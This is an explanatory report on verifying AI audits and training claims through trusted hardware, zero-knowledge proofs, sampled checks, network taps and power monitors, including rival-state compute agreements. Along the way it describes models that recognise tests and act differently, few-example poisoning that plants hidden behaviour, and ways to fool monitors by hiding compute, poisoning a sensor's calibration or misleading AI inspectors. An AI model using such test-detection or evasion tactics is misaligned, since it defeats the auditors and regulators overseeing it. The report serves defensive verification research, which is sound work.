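A model's audit scores depend on its system prompt as well as its weights. The Attestable Audits prototype, for example, used a prompt for a helpful assistant in the toxicity test and one for a professional summariser in the summary test. The auditor therefore has to test the prompt that the service will use, and the developer has to commit to it.

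A TEE can enforce this if the system prompt is part of what the chip measures. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* cites Microsoft Azure's confidential inference service, which publishes a policy listing the approved versions of the model, the software and the system prompt. The developer could keep the prompt secret by publishing only a commitment to it. The developer could also use a zero-knowledge proof to show that the model's input began with the committed prompt, followed by the user's question, but the proof system would have to support that extra statement.

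Filters raise the same problem. These are separate programs, often smaller models, that block dangerous questions or answers. If the auditor tested the model with a filter in March and the developer removed the filter by June, the weights would still match, but the service might be much more dangerous. The measured software in a TEE can include the filter, but a zero-knowledge proof of the main model does not cover it, so the developer would need a second proof that the filter ran and allowed the answer.

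Developers change filters often, for instance to block a newly discovered attack, and each change alters the measurement. If the weights, the system prompt and the filter had separate hashes, an auditor could approve a new filter without repeating every test of the model, and the user could see which part had changed.

Even if every part of the service matches what was audited, it may behave differently after the audit because a program can recognise that it is being tested. Scaramuzza and colleagues compare this with the 2015 Volkswagen scandal, in which cars' software behaved differently during emissions tests. Keeping the test questions secret makes this harder, since the developer can't give the model a list of them. But a model could still learn what safety tests usually look like, so the auditor should mix in questions that resemble ordinary use.

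## Proving how a frontier model was trained

Testing a finished model shows how it behaves, but some rules concern how the developer made it. The EU's AI Act, for example, puts general-purpose models in a stricter category if their training took more than about 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. In *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible* (June 2026), Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang point out that regulators depend on developers to report this number. To check it, a regulator would need evidence for a training claim, meaning a claim that a given amount of computation on given data produced the model's weights.

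### Why training is harder to prove than inference

Training repeats one kind of step many times. Suppose a model multiplies its input by a single weight, 2. For the input 3, the right answer is 9.

1. In the forward pass, the model calculates 2·3 = 6, which is 3 too low.
2. In the backward pass, the software works out how the error depends on the weight. This number, the gradient, is (6 − 9)·3 = −9.
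3. In the update, the software subtracts a tenth of the gradient from the weight, which becomes 2.9.

With the new weight, the model answers 8.7.

In a language model, each matrix product in the forward pass requires two more in the backward pass, so a training step takes about three times as much arithmetic as running the model on the same text. Most developers also use an optimizer such as Adam, which keeps two running averages for every weight and uses them to set the size of each update. A proof has to cover these averages too, because an incorrect average would distort later updates.

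The weights change at every training step, so a commitment to them is soon out of date. FlashProve takes about 39 minutes to commit to a model with 400 billion weights. Repeating that after each of 100,000 steps would take more than seven years on the same hardware.

Rounding is also a bigger problem in training than in inference. An inference provider can serve an integer version of a model and prove exactly what it served. In training, each step starts from the last one's result, so small differences accumulate, and an integer copy of a floating-point run would end with different weights. The developer could train in integers from the start, but according to Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues, no frontier model uses 8-bit integers for all of pre-training, the long first stage in which a model learns from general text.

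The scale is also much larger. Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B on 16,384 H100 chips, which had to exchange numbers throughout the run.

### Proofs of individual steps

The first proofs of training covered very simple models. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto*, a 2026 survey, credits Garg and colleagues with defining the zero-knowledge proof of training. Their 2023 experiments used logistic regression, a basic statistical method. *zkDL* (2023), by Sun and Zhang, extended such proofs to neural networks with many layers. It proves the layers in parallel rather than in the order training computes them. *A Framework for Cryptographic Verifiability of End-to-End AI Pipelines* (2025) reports that zkDL takes under a second to prove a training update on 64 examples for a network with 10 million weights.

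Kaizen, a 2024 system, combines the proofs of successive training steps into one short proof. *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) reports that Kaizen needs about 15 minutes per step for VGG-11, an image-recognition network.

*zkLoRA* (Liao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) handles much larger models by proving a kind of training that takes less computation. In low-rank adaptation (LoRA), the developer freezes the original weights and trains only small matrices that the model adds to them. The system, now called VeriLoRA, proves that the forward pass, the backward pass and the update were computed correctly. For OPT-13B, which has 13 billion weights, proving one training step on a single example took 249 seconds on an A100 GPU. Making the commitments took another 554 seconds.

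Xia, Xu and Wang (2026), in *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI*, measured the system again in November. For a model with 7 billion weights, proving a step took 5,000 times as long as the step itself with an input of 64 tokens, and 11,100 times as long with 2,048 tokens. For a model with 13 billion weights, proving a step took 327 seconds at the longer length. At that rate, proving one pass through 10,000 examples would take a GPU 38 days.

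Because LoRA leaves the original weights unchanged, the prover can reuse its commitment to them. Xia and colleagues found that opening this commitment took about 11.5 seconds for the 7-billion-weight model, regardless of input length. Full training changes the weights, so the prover can't reuse a commitment in this way. A LoRA proof also doesn't show how the developer made the original model.

In *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025), the prover folds the proofs of many such steps into one proof for each pass through the data, and then folds those into a single final proof. This makes the result easier to check, but the prover still has to prove every step.

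Liang and colleagues skip the training steps and test the finished model. In their protocol, the developer commits to the model, the auditor then chooses some text, and the developer proves how well the model predicts it. For a model with 13 billion weights and 512 tokens of text, proving the parts of the calculation that the prototype covers took 131 seconds. They call this a proof of training, but it supports only a score claim, because a developer could train on a banned dataset, or use ten times the permitted compute, and still produce a valid proof.

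| System | What it proves | Model | Proving time |
|---|---|---|---|
| zkDL | one update on 64 examples | 10 million weights | under 1 second |
| Kaizen | one training step | VGG-11 | about 15 minutes |
| VeriLoRA | one LoRA step on one example | 13 billion weights | 249 seconds, plus 554 for commitments |
| zkLLMPoT | a score on 512 tokens | 13 billion weights | 131 seconds for the parts covered |

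### The cost of proving every step

Baker and colleagues reported an estimate that proving a training run would cost about 500,000 times as much as the run itself. For a $100 million run, that would be $50 trillion. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues repeat the figure without deriving it, so it is best treated as an order-of-magnitude estimate.

The estimate dates from 2025 and may now be too high. Xia and colleagues' worst measured ratio, 11,100, would lower the cost to about $1.1 trillion, although that ratio comes from LoRA fine-tuning. FlashProve's overhead for inference is 72 to 94 times. Nobody has yet achieved that ratio for training, but if someone did, the proofs would still cost between $7 billion and $9 billion. Proving every step is therefore unaffordable even on optimistic assumptions, and the practical proposals all check a sample.

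### Stored checkpoints and partial re-running

The idea of sampling a training run is older than most of these proofs. In proof-of-learning, which Jia and colleagues introduced in 2021, the trainer regularly saves a copy of the weights, called a checkpoint, and records which data it used between checkpoints. A verifier picks some of these intervals, repeats the training from the earlier checkpoint and compares the result with the later one.

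Yonadav Shavit's *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023) turned this into a plan for enforcing rules on large training runs. Software built into the chips would occasionally record a snapshot of the weights in memory. The developer would keep enough information about the run to explain each snapshot, and inspectors would re-run parts of the training. Shavit also wanted governments to track the chips, so that nobody could train on machines the inspectors didn't know about.

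Re-running one interval in a hundred takes only about 1% of the original computation, but whoever does it needs the weights, data and code, which developers want to keep secret. Shavit considered using zero-knowledge proofs to avoid sharing them, but rejected the proofs as too inefficient for long training runs. Another problem that Baker and colleagues list as unsolved is how to detect data and code designed to fool a partial re-run.

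Liu and Sharma (2026), in *Training Witnesses*, adapted the approach to check single updates without giving outsiders the weights. Saving a copy of a large model after every update would slow training too much, so their system computes a small fingerprint of the weights instead. It multiplies each weight matrix by a fixed set of vectors and hashes the result. It also hashes the training data and the optimizer's averages. The developer's own machines repeat about 1% of the updates, and a small program checks the results and signs the record.

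This lengthened training by at most 19% for a model with 2 billion weights on two GPUs. The system detected undeclared training data almost every time there was enough of it to matter.

The weak point is the program that signs the record. It runs on the developer's computer, and Liu and Sharma assume that the developer cannot alter it, forge its behaviour or extract its code. They protect it by scrambling the code. That may be enough for the use they propose, a public leaderboard of research models, but a government checking a rival would need stronger assurance.

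### Proving random steps

Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues combine sampling with zero-knowledge proofs, so that the auditor never needs the weights. Their protocol works as follows.

1. Before training, the developer writes a complete description of one training step, including the model's architecture, the number formats and the order of the data. It publishes a commitment to this description, the dataset and the initial weights.
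2. The auditor picks random examples from the dataset. The developer runs one step on them and proves that the step followed the description.
3. During training, the developer hashes six sets of intermediate values in every layer at every step, and publishes the hashes in a chain that fixes their order.
4. A device belonging to the auditor, called a network tap, copies and hashes the traffic between servers.
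5. Once the chain is complete, the auditor reveals a random number that it committed to before the run. This number determines which steps, layers and values the developer has to prove.
6. The developer repeats the chosen calculations from stored weights. It proves in zero knowledge that they match the description, the published hashes and, where the values crossed the network, the tap's record.

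The developer makes every record except the tap's. Without the tap, the developer could invent a consistent set of hashes for a training run that never took place.

The proof covers the floating-point calculation that the GPU performed. It splits each number into three whole numbers, the sign, digits and exponent, and uses equations to check that the GPU multiplied, added and rounded correctly. This takes about 90 equations for every multiplication and addition.

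Freivalds' check, which would normally avoid most of that work, fails here because its two sides add numbers in different orders and so round differently. The auditor instead picks 4,605 entries of each matrix product and has the developer prove those. If at least 1% of the entries are wrong, the chance of missing all of them is at most 10⁻²⁰. Sampling entries makes the proof of a step about 100,000 times smaller.

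The description of the step stays secret, so the auditor doesn't learn the architecture. This answers another of Baker and colleagues' objections, that earlier methods would reveal the architecture.

### What the design would cost

Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues estimate that the protocol would add 2% to 10% to the cost of training a model like Llama 3.1 405B. The table uses an assumed training cost of $100 million.

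| Item | Estimated cost | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Making the arithmetic repeatable | $1.6–8.2 million | measured on a 7-billion-weight model and eight H100s |
| Hashing intermediate values | $0.5–1.5 million | target for software that nobody has written yet |
| Storing the weights from the last 100 steps | about $50,000 a year | 81 terabytes |
| Proofs for an example set of challenges | about $326,000 | assumed proving speed on 1,024 GPUs |

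The largest slowdown, which comes from making the arithmetic repeatable, is likely to grow. It was 1.6% with inputs of 2,048 tokens but 8.2% with 8,192. The test also split the work among GPUs in only one way. Large runs usually combine several, including tensor parallelism, in which GPUs inside a server share each matrix product. The settings that make communication between these GPUs repeatable cut its bandwidth by at least 64%. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues say this could add another 6% to 10% to the time each step takes, although they expect much of the delay to overlap with other work and propose new software to avoid it.

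The storage figure counts only the weights. Adam's averages would take up about four times as much space if the developer stored them as 32-bit numbers. To let the auditor challenge any step of a 100,000-step run, the developer would have to save the weights at every step, which alone would fill 81 petabytes. The developer could instead save occasional checkpoints, as in Shavit's plan, and recompute the steps between them. This works because the arithmetic is repeatable.

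### Whether sampling catches a short deviation

If an auditor fully checks 1,000 randomly chosen steps of a 100,000-step training run, any given step has a 1% chance of being checked. The chance is the same in Liu and Sharma's system, which repeats 1% of updates.

| False steps | Chance that the auditor checks at least one |
|---|---|
| 1,000 | 99.996% |
| 100 | 63% |
| 10 | 10% |
| 1 | 1% |

As with sampled answers, the auditor would probably miss brief cheating. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues acknowledge that their method offers detection rather than cryptographic certainty. The auditor would have to check about 26,000 steps to have a 95% chance of finding at least one of ten false ones.

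Even a brief deviation from the declared training can matter a great deal. Souly and colleagues found in 2025 that the number of poisoned examples needed to plant hidden behaviour in a model stays almost constant as models grow, so these examples make up a smaller share of a larger run. Liu and Sharma tested undeclared data spread evenly over the run, which is easier to detect than data an attacker concentrates in a few updates.

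If the developer could load weights without the tap recording it, a single false update could replace the model with a different one. Every later update would be correct, and the auditor would have a 1% chance of checking the false one. Jia and colleagues had the verifier re-run the largest updates, which should expose the replacement. This check would be less useful against a small change that plants a hidden behaviour, and it would require the developer to prove how large each update was.

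The example budget of $326,000 buys less protection than the table suggests. A full check of one step takes 1,024 GPUs about seven hours and costs around $14,000, so checking 1,000 steps would cost $14 million, or 14% of the training budget. The example budget pays for only ten full checks. Most of the rest goes on 10,000 small checks, each covering one operation, and a single step of this model contains more than 2,600 matrix products. Small checks would soon expose a developer that falsified most of the operations in 1% of its steps, but would probably miss one that falsified a single operation in each of those steps.

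Compute limits are easier to enforce, because the ways of exceeding them leave more traces:

- **A larger model.** The weights no longer fit the shapes in the committed description, so an opened weight has the wrong position in the Merkle tree.
- **More data.** If the developer trained on twice the declared data, half of the inputs are missing from the commitment, and seven random checks have a 99% chance of finding one.
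- **More steps.** The tap records more rounds of communication than the developer declared.

Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues put the cost of these checks at $15,000 to $25,000. Each proof can also include a running total of operations and fail if the total exceeds a preset limit. The checks provide no information about training outside the cluster with the tap.

### What nobody has built yet

The protocol is a design, not a working system. Its authors estimate that a deployable proof of concept would take about 36 months, which would mean mid-2029, and list thirteen open problems. They consider three of these critical:

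- making the backward pass through the attention step repeatable without slowing it much, since current software slows it by 23% to 82%
- matching the bytes on the network to the numbers in the model, because the standard communication software has no fixed format
- proving a complete backward pass in native floating point for a transformer, the type of network behind language models, with at least a million weights

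The last is the riskiest, because nobody has yet proved a language model's backward pass in the floating-point arithmetic that GPUs use. VeriLoRA proves a backward pass in whole-number arithmetic. If a floating-point proof is impossible, the protocol will need a new design.

The design also leaves out much of how developers now train frontier models, including mixture-of-experts models, reinforcement learning after pre-training, and runs spread over several data centres. Reinforcement learning is difficult because the model generates some of its own training data, so the developer can't commit to all the data in advance. The tap also can't capture traffic between GPUs in the same server.

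GPUs occasionally produce a wrong number without reporting a fault. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues expect between 100 and 1,000 such errors in a training run the size of Llama 3.1 405B's. An honest developer could therefore fail a check, and a dishonest one could blame a failed check on the hardware.

### Training inside trusted hardware

Trusted hardware can verify every training step instead of a sample. The chips attest to a training program that checks each batch of data against the committed dataset and signs a hash of the final weights. This also avoids the overhead of making the arithmetic repeatable. If the hardware and the program are sound, inserting one false update is as hard as inserting many.

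In Asad and Grunseid's tests on one server with eight B200 GPUs, confidential mode made training steps 11% to 24% longer. A run on 16,384 GPUs would need 2,048 such servers, and the traffic between them could slow it further.

A large cluster also gives an attacker more chips to steal a signing key from. GPUs in different servers usually process different examples and average their gradients. A developer with one stolen key could add a machine that sends false gradients, and the genuine machines would accept them.

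Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues object that rival states could not agree to trust the chips, because only a few companies make them. They also estimate that chips designed specifically for verification would take six to ten years to develop and install.

AFTUNE re-runs a sample of blocks inside a TEE, an approach that also works for fine-tuning and needs far fewer trusted chips. Xia and colleagues report that recording the necessary values slowed fine-tuning by 11% to 36%. For a model with 14 billion weights, the records took up 179 to 304 gigabytes for every 2,048 examples. At that rate, a million examples would need 87 to 148 terabytes.

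### Training with MPC

The models trained with MPC so far are much smaller than frontier models. In 2022, Piranha, a system for running MPC on GPUs, trained a version of the image-recognition network VGG in a little over a day.

SIGMA's inference speed on the 13-billion-weight Llama 2 gives an idea of what training a language model would require. Meta trained that model on 2 trillion tokens. At 38 seconds for every 128 tokens, the forward passes alone would take almost 19,000 years on the same two machines, and the backward passes would take longer still. More machines would shorten the time but not reduce the total work or the data that the parties have to exchange.

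Most MPC protocols can't detect cheating, so they are more useful when several organisations, such as hospitals, want to train a small model together without showing one another their records.

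## Combining mechanisms when no chipmaker is trusted by all

Trusted hardware is the only one of the three mechanisms with low enough overhead to cover every step of a frontier training run, but both sides have to trust the company that made the chips. If the United States and China agreed to limit training, China would worry that Nvidia, an American company, might help the US government forge attestations about American data centres, and that Nvidia chips in Chinese data centres could leak China's model weights. The United States would have the same doubts about chips from Huawei.

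### Six layers

Baker and colleagues propose six layers of verification. Any one layer, if complete, could in principle check every subgoal of an agreement, so a state could use several in case one fails.

| Layer | What it does | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in AI chips | Chips record and sign what they run | Untrusted suppliers and insecure designs |
| Network taps | Separate devices log data passing between chips | The strongest versions need redesigned networking hardware |
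| Analogue sensors | Power meters and similar devices help estimate total computation, while trusted chips re-run declared work | Imprecise |
| Whistleblower programmes | Staff report violations | Depends on how many people know, and on their loyalty |
| Interviews | Inspectors question staff | Staff may lie successfully |
| National intelligence | Spies and intercepted messages reveal violations | Hard for third parties to check |

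Only the first layer relies on the AI chips themselves, and Baker and colleagues consider its security problems severe. They cite Intel's count of 55 vulnerabilities found in its own and AMD's security technologies in 2024. Vendors often can't fix a hardware flaw once a chip is made, and replacing four million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

Deliberate sabotage is even harder to rule out. Cankaya's *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* mentions a demonstration in which researchers sabotaged a chip by changing only the distribution of chemical impurities in its silicon. The circuit layout stayed the same, so even an electron microscope would be unlikely to reveal the change.

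Taps and sensors avoid some of these problems because they are separate from the AI chips and can be much simpler. Both governments could help design them, take apart a random sample, and limit what the rest can transmit. But the governments would have to infer what a chip is doing from external measurements, and precise monitoring might require a device for every chip, or millions in total.

### A guarantee processor beside each chip

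Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees (FlexHEG) would put the checking device next to the AI chip. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) describes a tamper-proof enclosure that holds the AI chip, its memory and an additional "guarantee processor", which encrypts and signs data from the AI chip. Processors in different enclosures can combine their records, which could show that a whole cluster trained a model with less than a given amount of computation, without revealing the exact amount. The guarantee processor could also block work that breaks the rules.

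Rival states could accept the same processor only if both could inspect it. *FlexHEG Interim Report 2024* (2024) therefore calls for a fully open-source design that can resist tampering by states. For verification alone, *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) requires only that the enclosure reveal any tampering, so that nobody could secretly alter a large number of devices. Publishing the design would not prove that the factory followed it, so inspectors would still have to compare finished processors with the plans.

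In *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, Ansari (2026) considers a single guarantee processor easier to protect than security circuits spread across the AI chip. However, the processor would be a single point of failure, and nobody has published how much it would slow the chip by handling all the chip's incoming and outgoing data.

Estimates of how long such hardware would take depend on how much of it has to be new. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) estimates one to three years for adding a secure processor and enclosure to existing chips or servers, and two to five years for new chips, including the time to replace most of the old ones. Ansari cites an estimate of five and a half to eight years for counters built into AI chips, including four years for deployment. The longest estimate, from Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues, is six to ten years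 for purpose-built verification chips. An agreement that had to work by 2028 would probably have to rely on devices added to existing machines.

### What a valid proof leaves out

Even perfect hardware would not settle the completeness claim. A government could declare 10,000 chips, provide a valid proof for every answer they produce, and train a banned model on another 10,000 undeclared chips. Attestation and MPC would not reveal the undeclared chips either.

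The government could also misuse the declared chips. An inference proof shows that an answer is correct, but not how much work the chips did to produce it. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) cites research showing that a "hollow" model can pass such proofs with little computation. If some of a model's layers contained only zeros, for example, the server could skip them and use the time for something else.

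Baker and colleagues propose compute accounting to detect this. The verifier estimates the chips' total computation and checks whether the declared work accounts for it. A power meter could help with the estimate because every operation uses energy, but the energy per operation varies with the number format, the values and the chip's settings.

Suppose the declared work consists of 100 operations, each of which could plausibly use between 1 and 1.5 joules. The verifier has to accept any reading up to 150 joules. A cheat who does the declared work at 1 joule per operation has 50 joules left, enough for 100 hidden operations at half a joule each. Kimpson and colleagues express the limit as

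hidden operations ≤ ((r_high − r_low) × declared operations + ΔE) / r_hidden

where r_high and r_low are the highest and lowest plausible energy costs of a declared operation, r_hidden is the lowest cost of a hidden one, and ΔE is the uncertainty about energy used for other purposes, such as cooling. The hidden work also has to fit into the time that the declared work leaves free.

Kimpson and colleagues calculated from measurements on A100 chips that a power meter alone might miss hidden work equal to 1.16 times the machine's declared capacity. The figure can exceed 1 because hidden work may use a faster number format. This is a cautious upper bound, but they also constructed a cheating schedule that hid at least 0.41 of capacity. With all the additional restrictions they considered, including re-running the declared work, the bound fell to 0.059. For 10,000 chips, that would still equal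 the computation of 590 chips at full speed.

Sensors work better when they only have to distinguish one kind of work from another. In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Kimpson (2026) attached a current probe to one H200 and recorded the permitted activity, running a small language model and idling. Software fitted only to these recordings flagged at least 99.9% of the five-second windows that contained training, even when Kimpson disguised the training in five ways. In continuous monitoring, the software detected all 188 bursts of training hidden among inference, with a median delay of three seconds and one false alarm in 8.8 hours.

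The operator could undermine this method by secretly training while the inspectors recorded the permitted work. When Kimpson added 18 windows of training to the 340 used to set the alarm threshold, the monitor missed every window of one type of hidden training and gave no sign that anything was wrong. The experiment used a model with only 168 million weights and did not test an operator who adapted to the monitor, so it is weak evidence about a large cluster run by a hostile state.

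Finding undeclared buildings requires other methods. Baker and colleagues suggest tracking chips from manufacture to destruction, supported by inspections, satellite images and intelligence. Staff are another source of information, because many people work on a large model. OpenAI's GPT-4 paper lists 287 contributors and Google's Gemini paper lists 1,254. Staff will become a less useful source if AI takes over more of the work and fewer people know what a company is doing.

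### Checking without a shared chip

Cankaya proposes a system for declared data centres in which neither side has to trust the other's chips.

1. Optical splitters copy the traffic that enters and leaves a group of servers. A tap hashes the copy and sends only the hashes to the verifier. The prover gets a copy of the tap's output and checks that it contains nothing else.
2. The verifier later picks some of the hashes at random. The prover takes the matching traffic into a sealed room in its own data centre.
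3. Three computers in the room repeat the declared computation. The prover trusts one of them, the verifier trusts another, and a third party trusts the last.
4. A result leaves the room only if all three computers agree.

Both sides only have to inspect simple analogue parts, such as a splitter made from fused strands of glass. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) applies the same principle to the tap and checks its hashes with several processors, none of which both sides trust.

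The taps also make it harder to get the results of hidden work out of the building. *Verifying AI Compute by Bounding Unexplained Information Exfiltration* proposes measuring how well an approved computation predicts each token that leaves. If the computation predicts nearly every token, the output can hide little else. Rinberg and colleagues used the same reasoning to limit the theft of weights, but here the prover is the one suspected of sending data out secretly. A prover might still send data by radio or through the power lines, so Cankaya adds enclosures, filters and jamming.

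### What a second vendor changes

Suppose an auditor runs a test in two TEEs from different vendors and accepts the score only if both sign it. Assume each TEE independently has a 10% chance of being breakable.

An attacker has to break both TEEs to forge the score, which has a probability of 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01. But both TEEs hold the full weights, so a thief has to break only one to steal them. The probability of breaking at least one is 1 − 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.19, almost twice the risk with a single TEE.

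Splitting the weights between the TEEs with MPC reduces the risk of theft to 0.01, because a thief needs both shares. But in a semi-honest protocol, either party can change the result without detection, so the risk of a false score rises to 0.19. A protocol with malicious security brings the risk of a false score back down.

| Arrangement | False score | Stolen weights |
|---|---|---|
| One TEE | 0.10 | 0.10 |
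| Two TEEs with full copies, which must agree | 0.01 | 0.19 |
| Two TEEs with shares, semi-honest MPC | 0.19 | 0.01 |
| Two TEEs with shares, MPC with malicious security | 0.01 | 0.01 |

The last row looks best, but MPC is still far too slow for frontier models. In every arrangement with two TEEs, an attacker who breaks one can also prevent the audit from finishing.

If one chip were American and the other Chinese, each government would trust its own and assume that the other was compromised, rather than assign both the same 10%. Matching results from the two chips would still convince both governments, because a forger would have to break the chip each one trusts. But the government that owned the weights would expect the other side's chip to leak them.

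Cankaya's sealed room reduces this risk by controlling what leaves it. The verifier's computer can read the weights, but it can send out only a result that the other two computers have also produced. It could still leak one bit at a time by deliberately producing a different result, so Cankaya wants the two sides to agree on how many mismatches they will tolerate.

### Whether the failures are independent

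The figure of 0.01 is correct only if the two vendors' weaknesses are independent. If half of each TEE's 10% risk comes from a flaw that both share, the chance that an attacker can break both rises from 1% to about 5.3%. The chance of breaking at least one falls from 19% to about 15%.

Systems built on different makers' chips often share weaknesses. The physical attacks of October 2025 worked on both Intel and AMD technology, because both encrypt memory in a similar way and send it over wires that an attacker can reach. Different chips may also run the same software. NEAR AI and Phala, for example, both build on dstack, so a serious bug in dstack could affect both companies whatever processors they used.

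Baker and colleagues suggest comparing results from different suppliers' chips to detect backdoors that the suppliers have not coordinated. But a government could secretly order two companies under its control to coordinate theirs, so using two American vendors would protect China much less than the multiplication implies. Cankaya wants the three computers in the sealed room to have separately sourced parts and as little common code as possible. Different chips also round differently, so the computers would have to reproduce the original chip's arithmetic exactly, as in Cankaya's earlier work. Otherwise, their results would differ even when nobody had cheated.

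### Pairing a small trusted chip with a fast untrusted one

Another way to combine mechanisms is to have trusted hardware check computations done on untrusted hardware. Florian Tramèr and Dan Boneh introduced this approach in 2019 with Slalom, a system in which an ordinary GPU computes a neural network's matrix products for an Intel TEE. The TEE checks each product with Freivalds' method and computes the other operations itself. On image-recognition networks, Slalom was 6 to 20 times as fast as running everything in the TEE.

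Slalom can also hide the user's input from the GPU. Suppose the input is 7, the weight is 3, and numbers wrap around at 101.

1. Before the input arrives, the TEE picks a random mask, 60, and calculates 3 × 60, which wraps around to 79.
2. It adds the mask to the input and sends the GPU 67.
3. The GPU returns 3 × 67, which wraps around to 100.
4. The TEE subtracts 79 and gets 21, the correct product.

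The TEE needs a new mask for each input, and preparing the masks takes as many multiplications as the GPU saves it, although the TEE can do this work in advance. Slalom protects the user's data from the GPU's owner, but it can't keep a model secret because the GPU sees the weights.

Cankaya uses a similar division of labour inside the sealed room. A small trusted device sends the declared inputs to an ordinary AI chip and compares the chip's result with the prover's claim. The device doesn't send the claim to the chip, so a sabotaged chip wouldn't have the false answer it would need to return. The prover supplies the inputs, however, and could try to hide the false answer in them. Freivalds' check would still catch the false answer because it tests the matrix product itself.

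### Adding proofs to a TEE

A provider could attest every request and add zero-knowledge proofs for a random sample. The proofs would probably expose an attacker who broke the TEE and falsified many answers, but a user worried about a single targeted answer would still depend on the TEE.

The provider could also run the prover inside a TEE. Cryptography would guarantee that the answer was correct, and the TEE would keep the cloud operator from reading the weights that the prover needs. An attacker who broke the TEE could steal the weights but still couldn't prove a false answer. If the attested program generated the proof's random numbers correctly, an intruder outside the TEE also couldn't replace them with stolen weights. For a developer that rents its machines, this is better than two TEEs that each hold a full copy of the weights, because it strengthens integrity without giving a thief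 a second copy to target.

### Whether the extra layers are worth it

Supporters of layering point out that a state cheating in secret has to evade every check each time. If it has a 70% chance of evading each of three independent checks, it has only a 34% chance of evading all three. Layers can also protect each other. Baker and colleagues note that sabotaging a chip design would involve many people at the manufacturer, any of whom might talk to an inspector.

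The same arithmetic applies to false alarms. If each of six layers wrongly reports a violation in 5% of years, at least one will do so in about 26% of years. Cankaya warns that an agreement would soon collapse if the verifier treated every technical fault as cheating, and that a party could disguise cheating as faults if the verifier ignored them. The parties would need to agree how to investigate alarms before the first one occurred.

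More components also mean more software to get wrong. A second chip running the same badly configured software would not have prevented the break-ins at private inference services. An extra layer is worth adding if it covers a gap the other layers leave or fails for different reasons than they do. For example, a second proof that declared answers are correct would not help find an undeclared data centre.

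One well-configured TEE is probably enough for an ordinary company choosing a cloud service. Rival governments have much stronger reasons to accept the complexity of combining mechanisms, since neither can rely on a single vendor and both may face cheating backed by a state's resources.

### Inference proofs in an agreement to pace AI

In July 2026, people at the major AI developers asked the US government to support tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development* argues that verification would let the US and China slow down without trusting each other. Amodo develops verification hardware, so it has a commercial interest in the idea.

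Under one rule that Cankaya suggests for such an agreement, governments could run only approved AI systems, even inside their own companies. Each developer would publish a commitment to an approved model. The verifier would then pick random answers from the declared data centres, and the prover would show that they came from that model. Cankaya's main plan is to re-run them in the sealed room, then switch to zero-knowledge proofs once they become practical. With proofs, the verifier's computer would not need to handle the weights.

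Proofs are now fast enough for this kind of sampling. At FlashProve's speed, one H100 could prove 3,000 randomly chosen answers in about eight hours, which would give a 95% chance of detecting an unapproved model that produced 0.1% of the answers. FlashProve's short window and its integer model are more serious obstacles than the proving time. A government might also refuse to reveal its model's architecture to a rival.

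The proofs would also need taps. A proof does not show which chips produced an answer, and a government could leave a banned model's output off the list the verifier chooses from. A tap determines what is on that list by hashing everything that leaves the declared machines.

Cankaya thinks the hardest violation to detect is the secret use of an approved model for a banned purpose, such as a covert influence campaign. The proof would be valid because the approved model did write the text, so a person or software would still have to read the text and judge its purpose. Cankaya would have AI inspectors do this in the sealed room, but notes that the text might contain instructions designed to mislead them.
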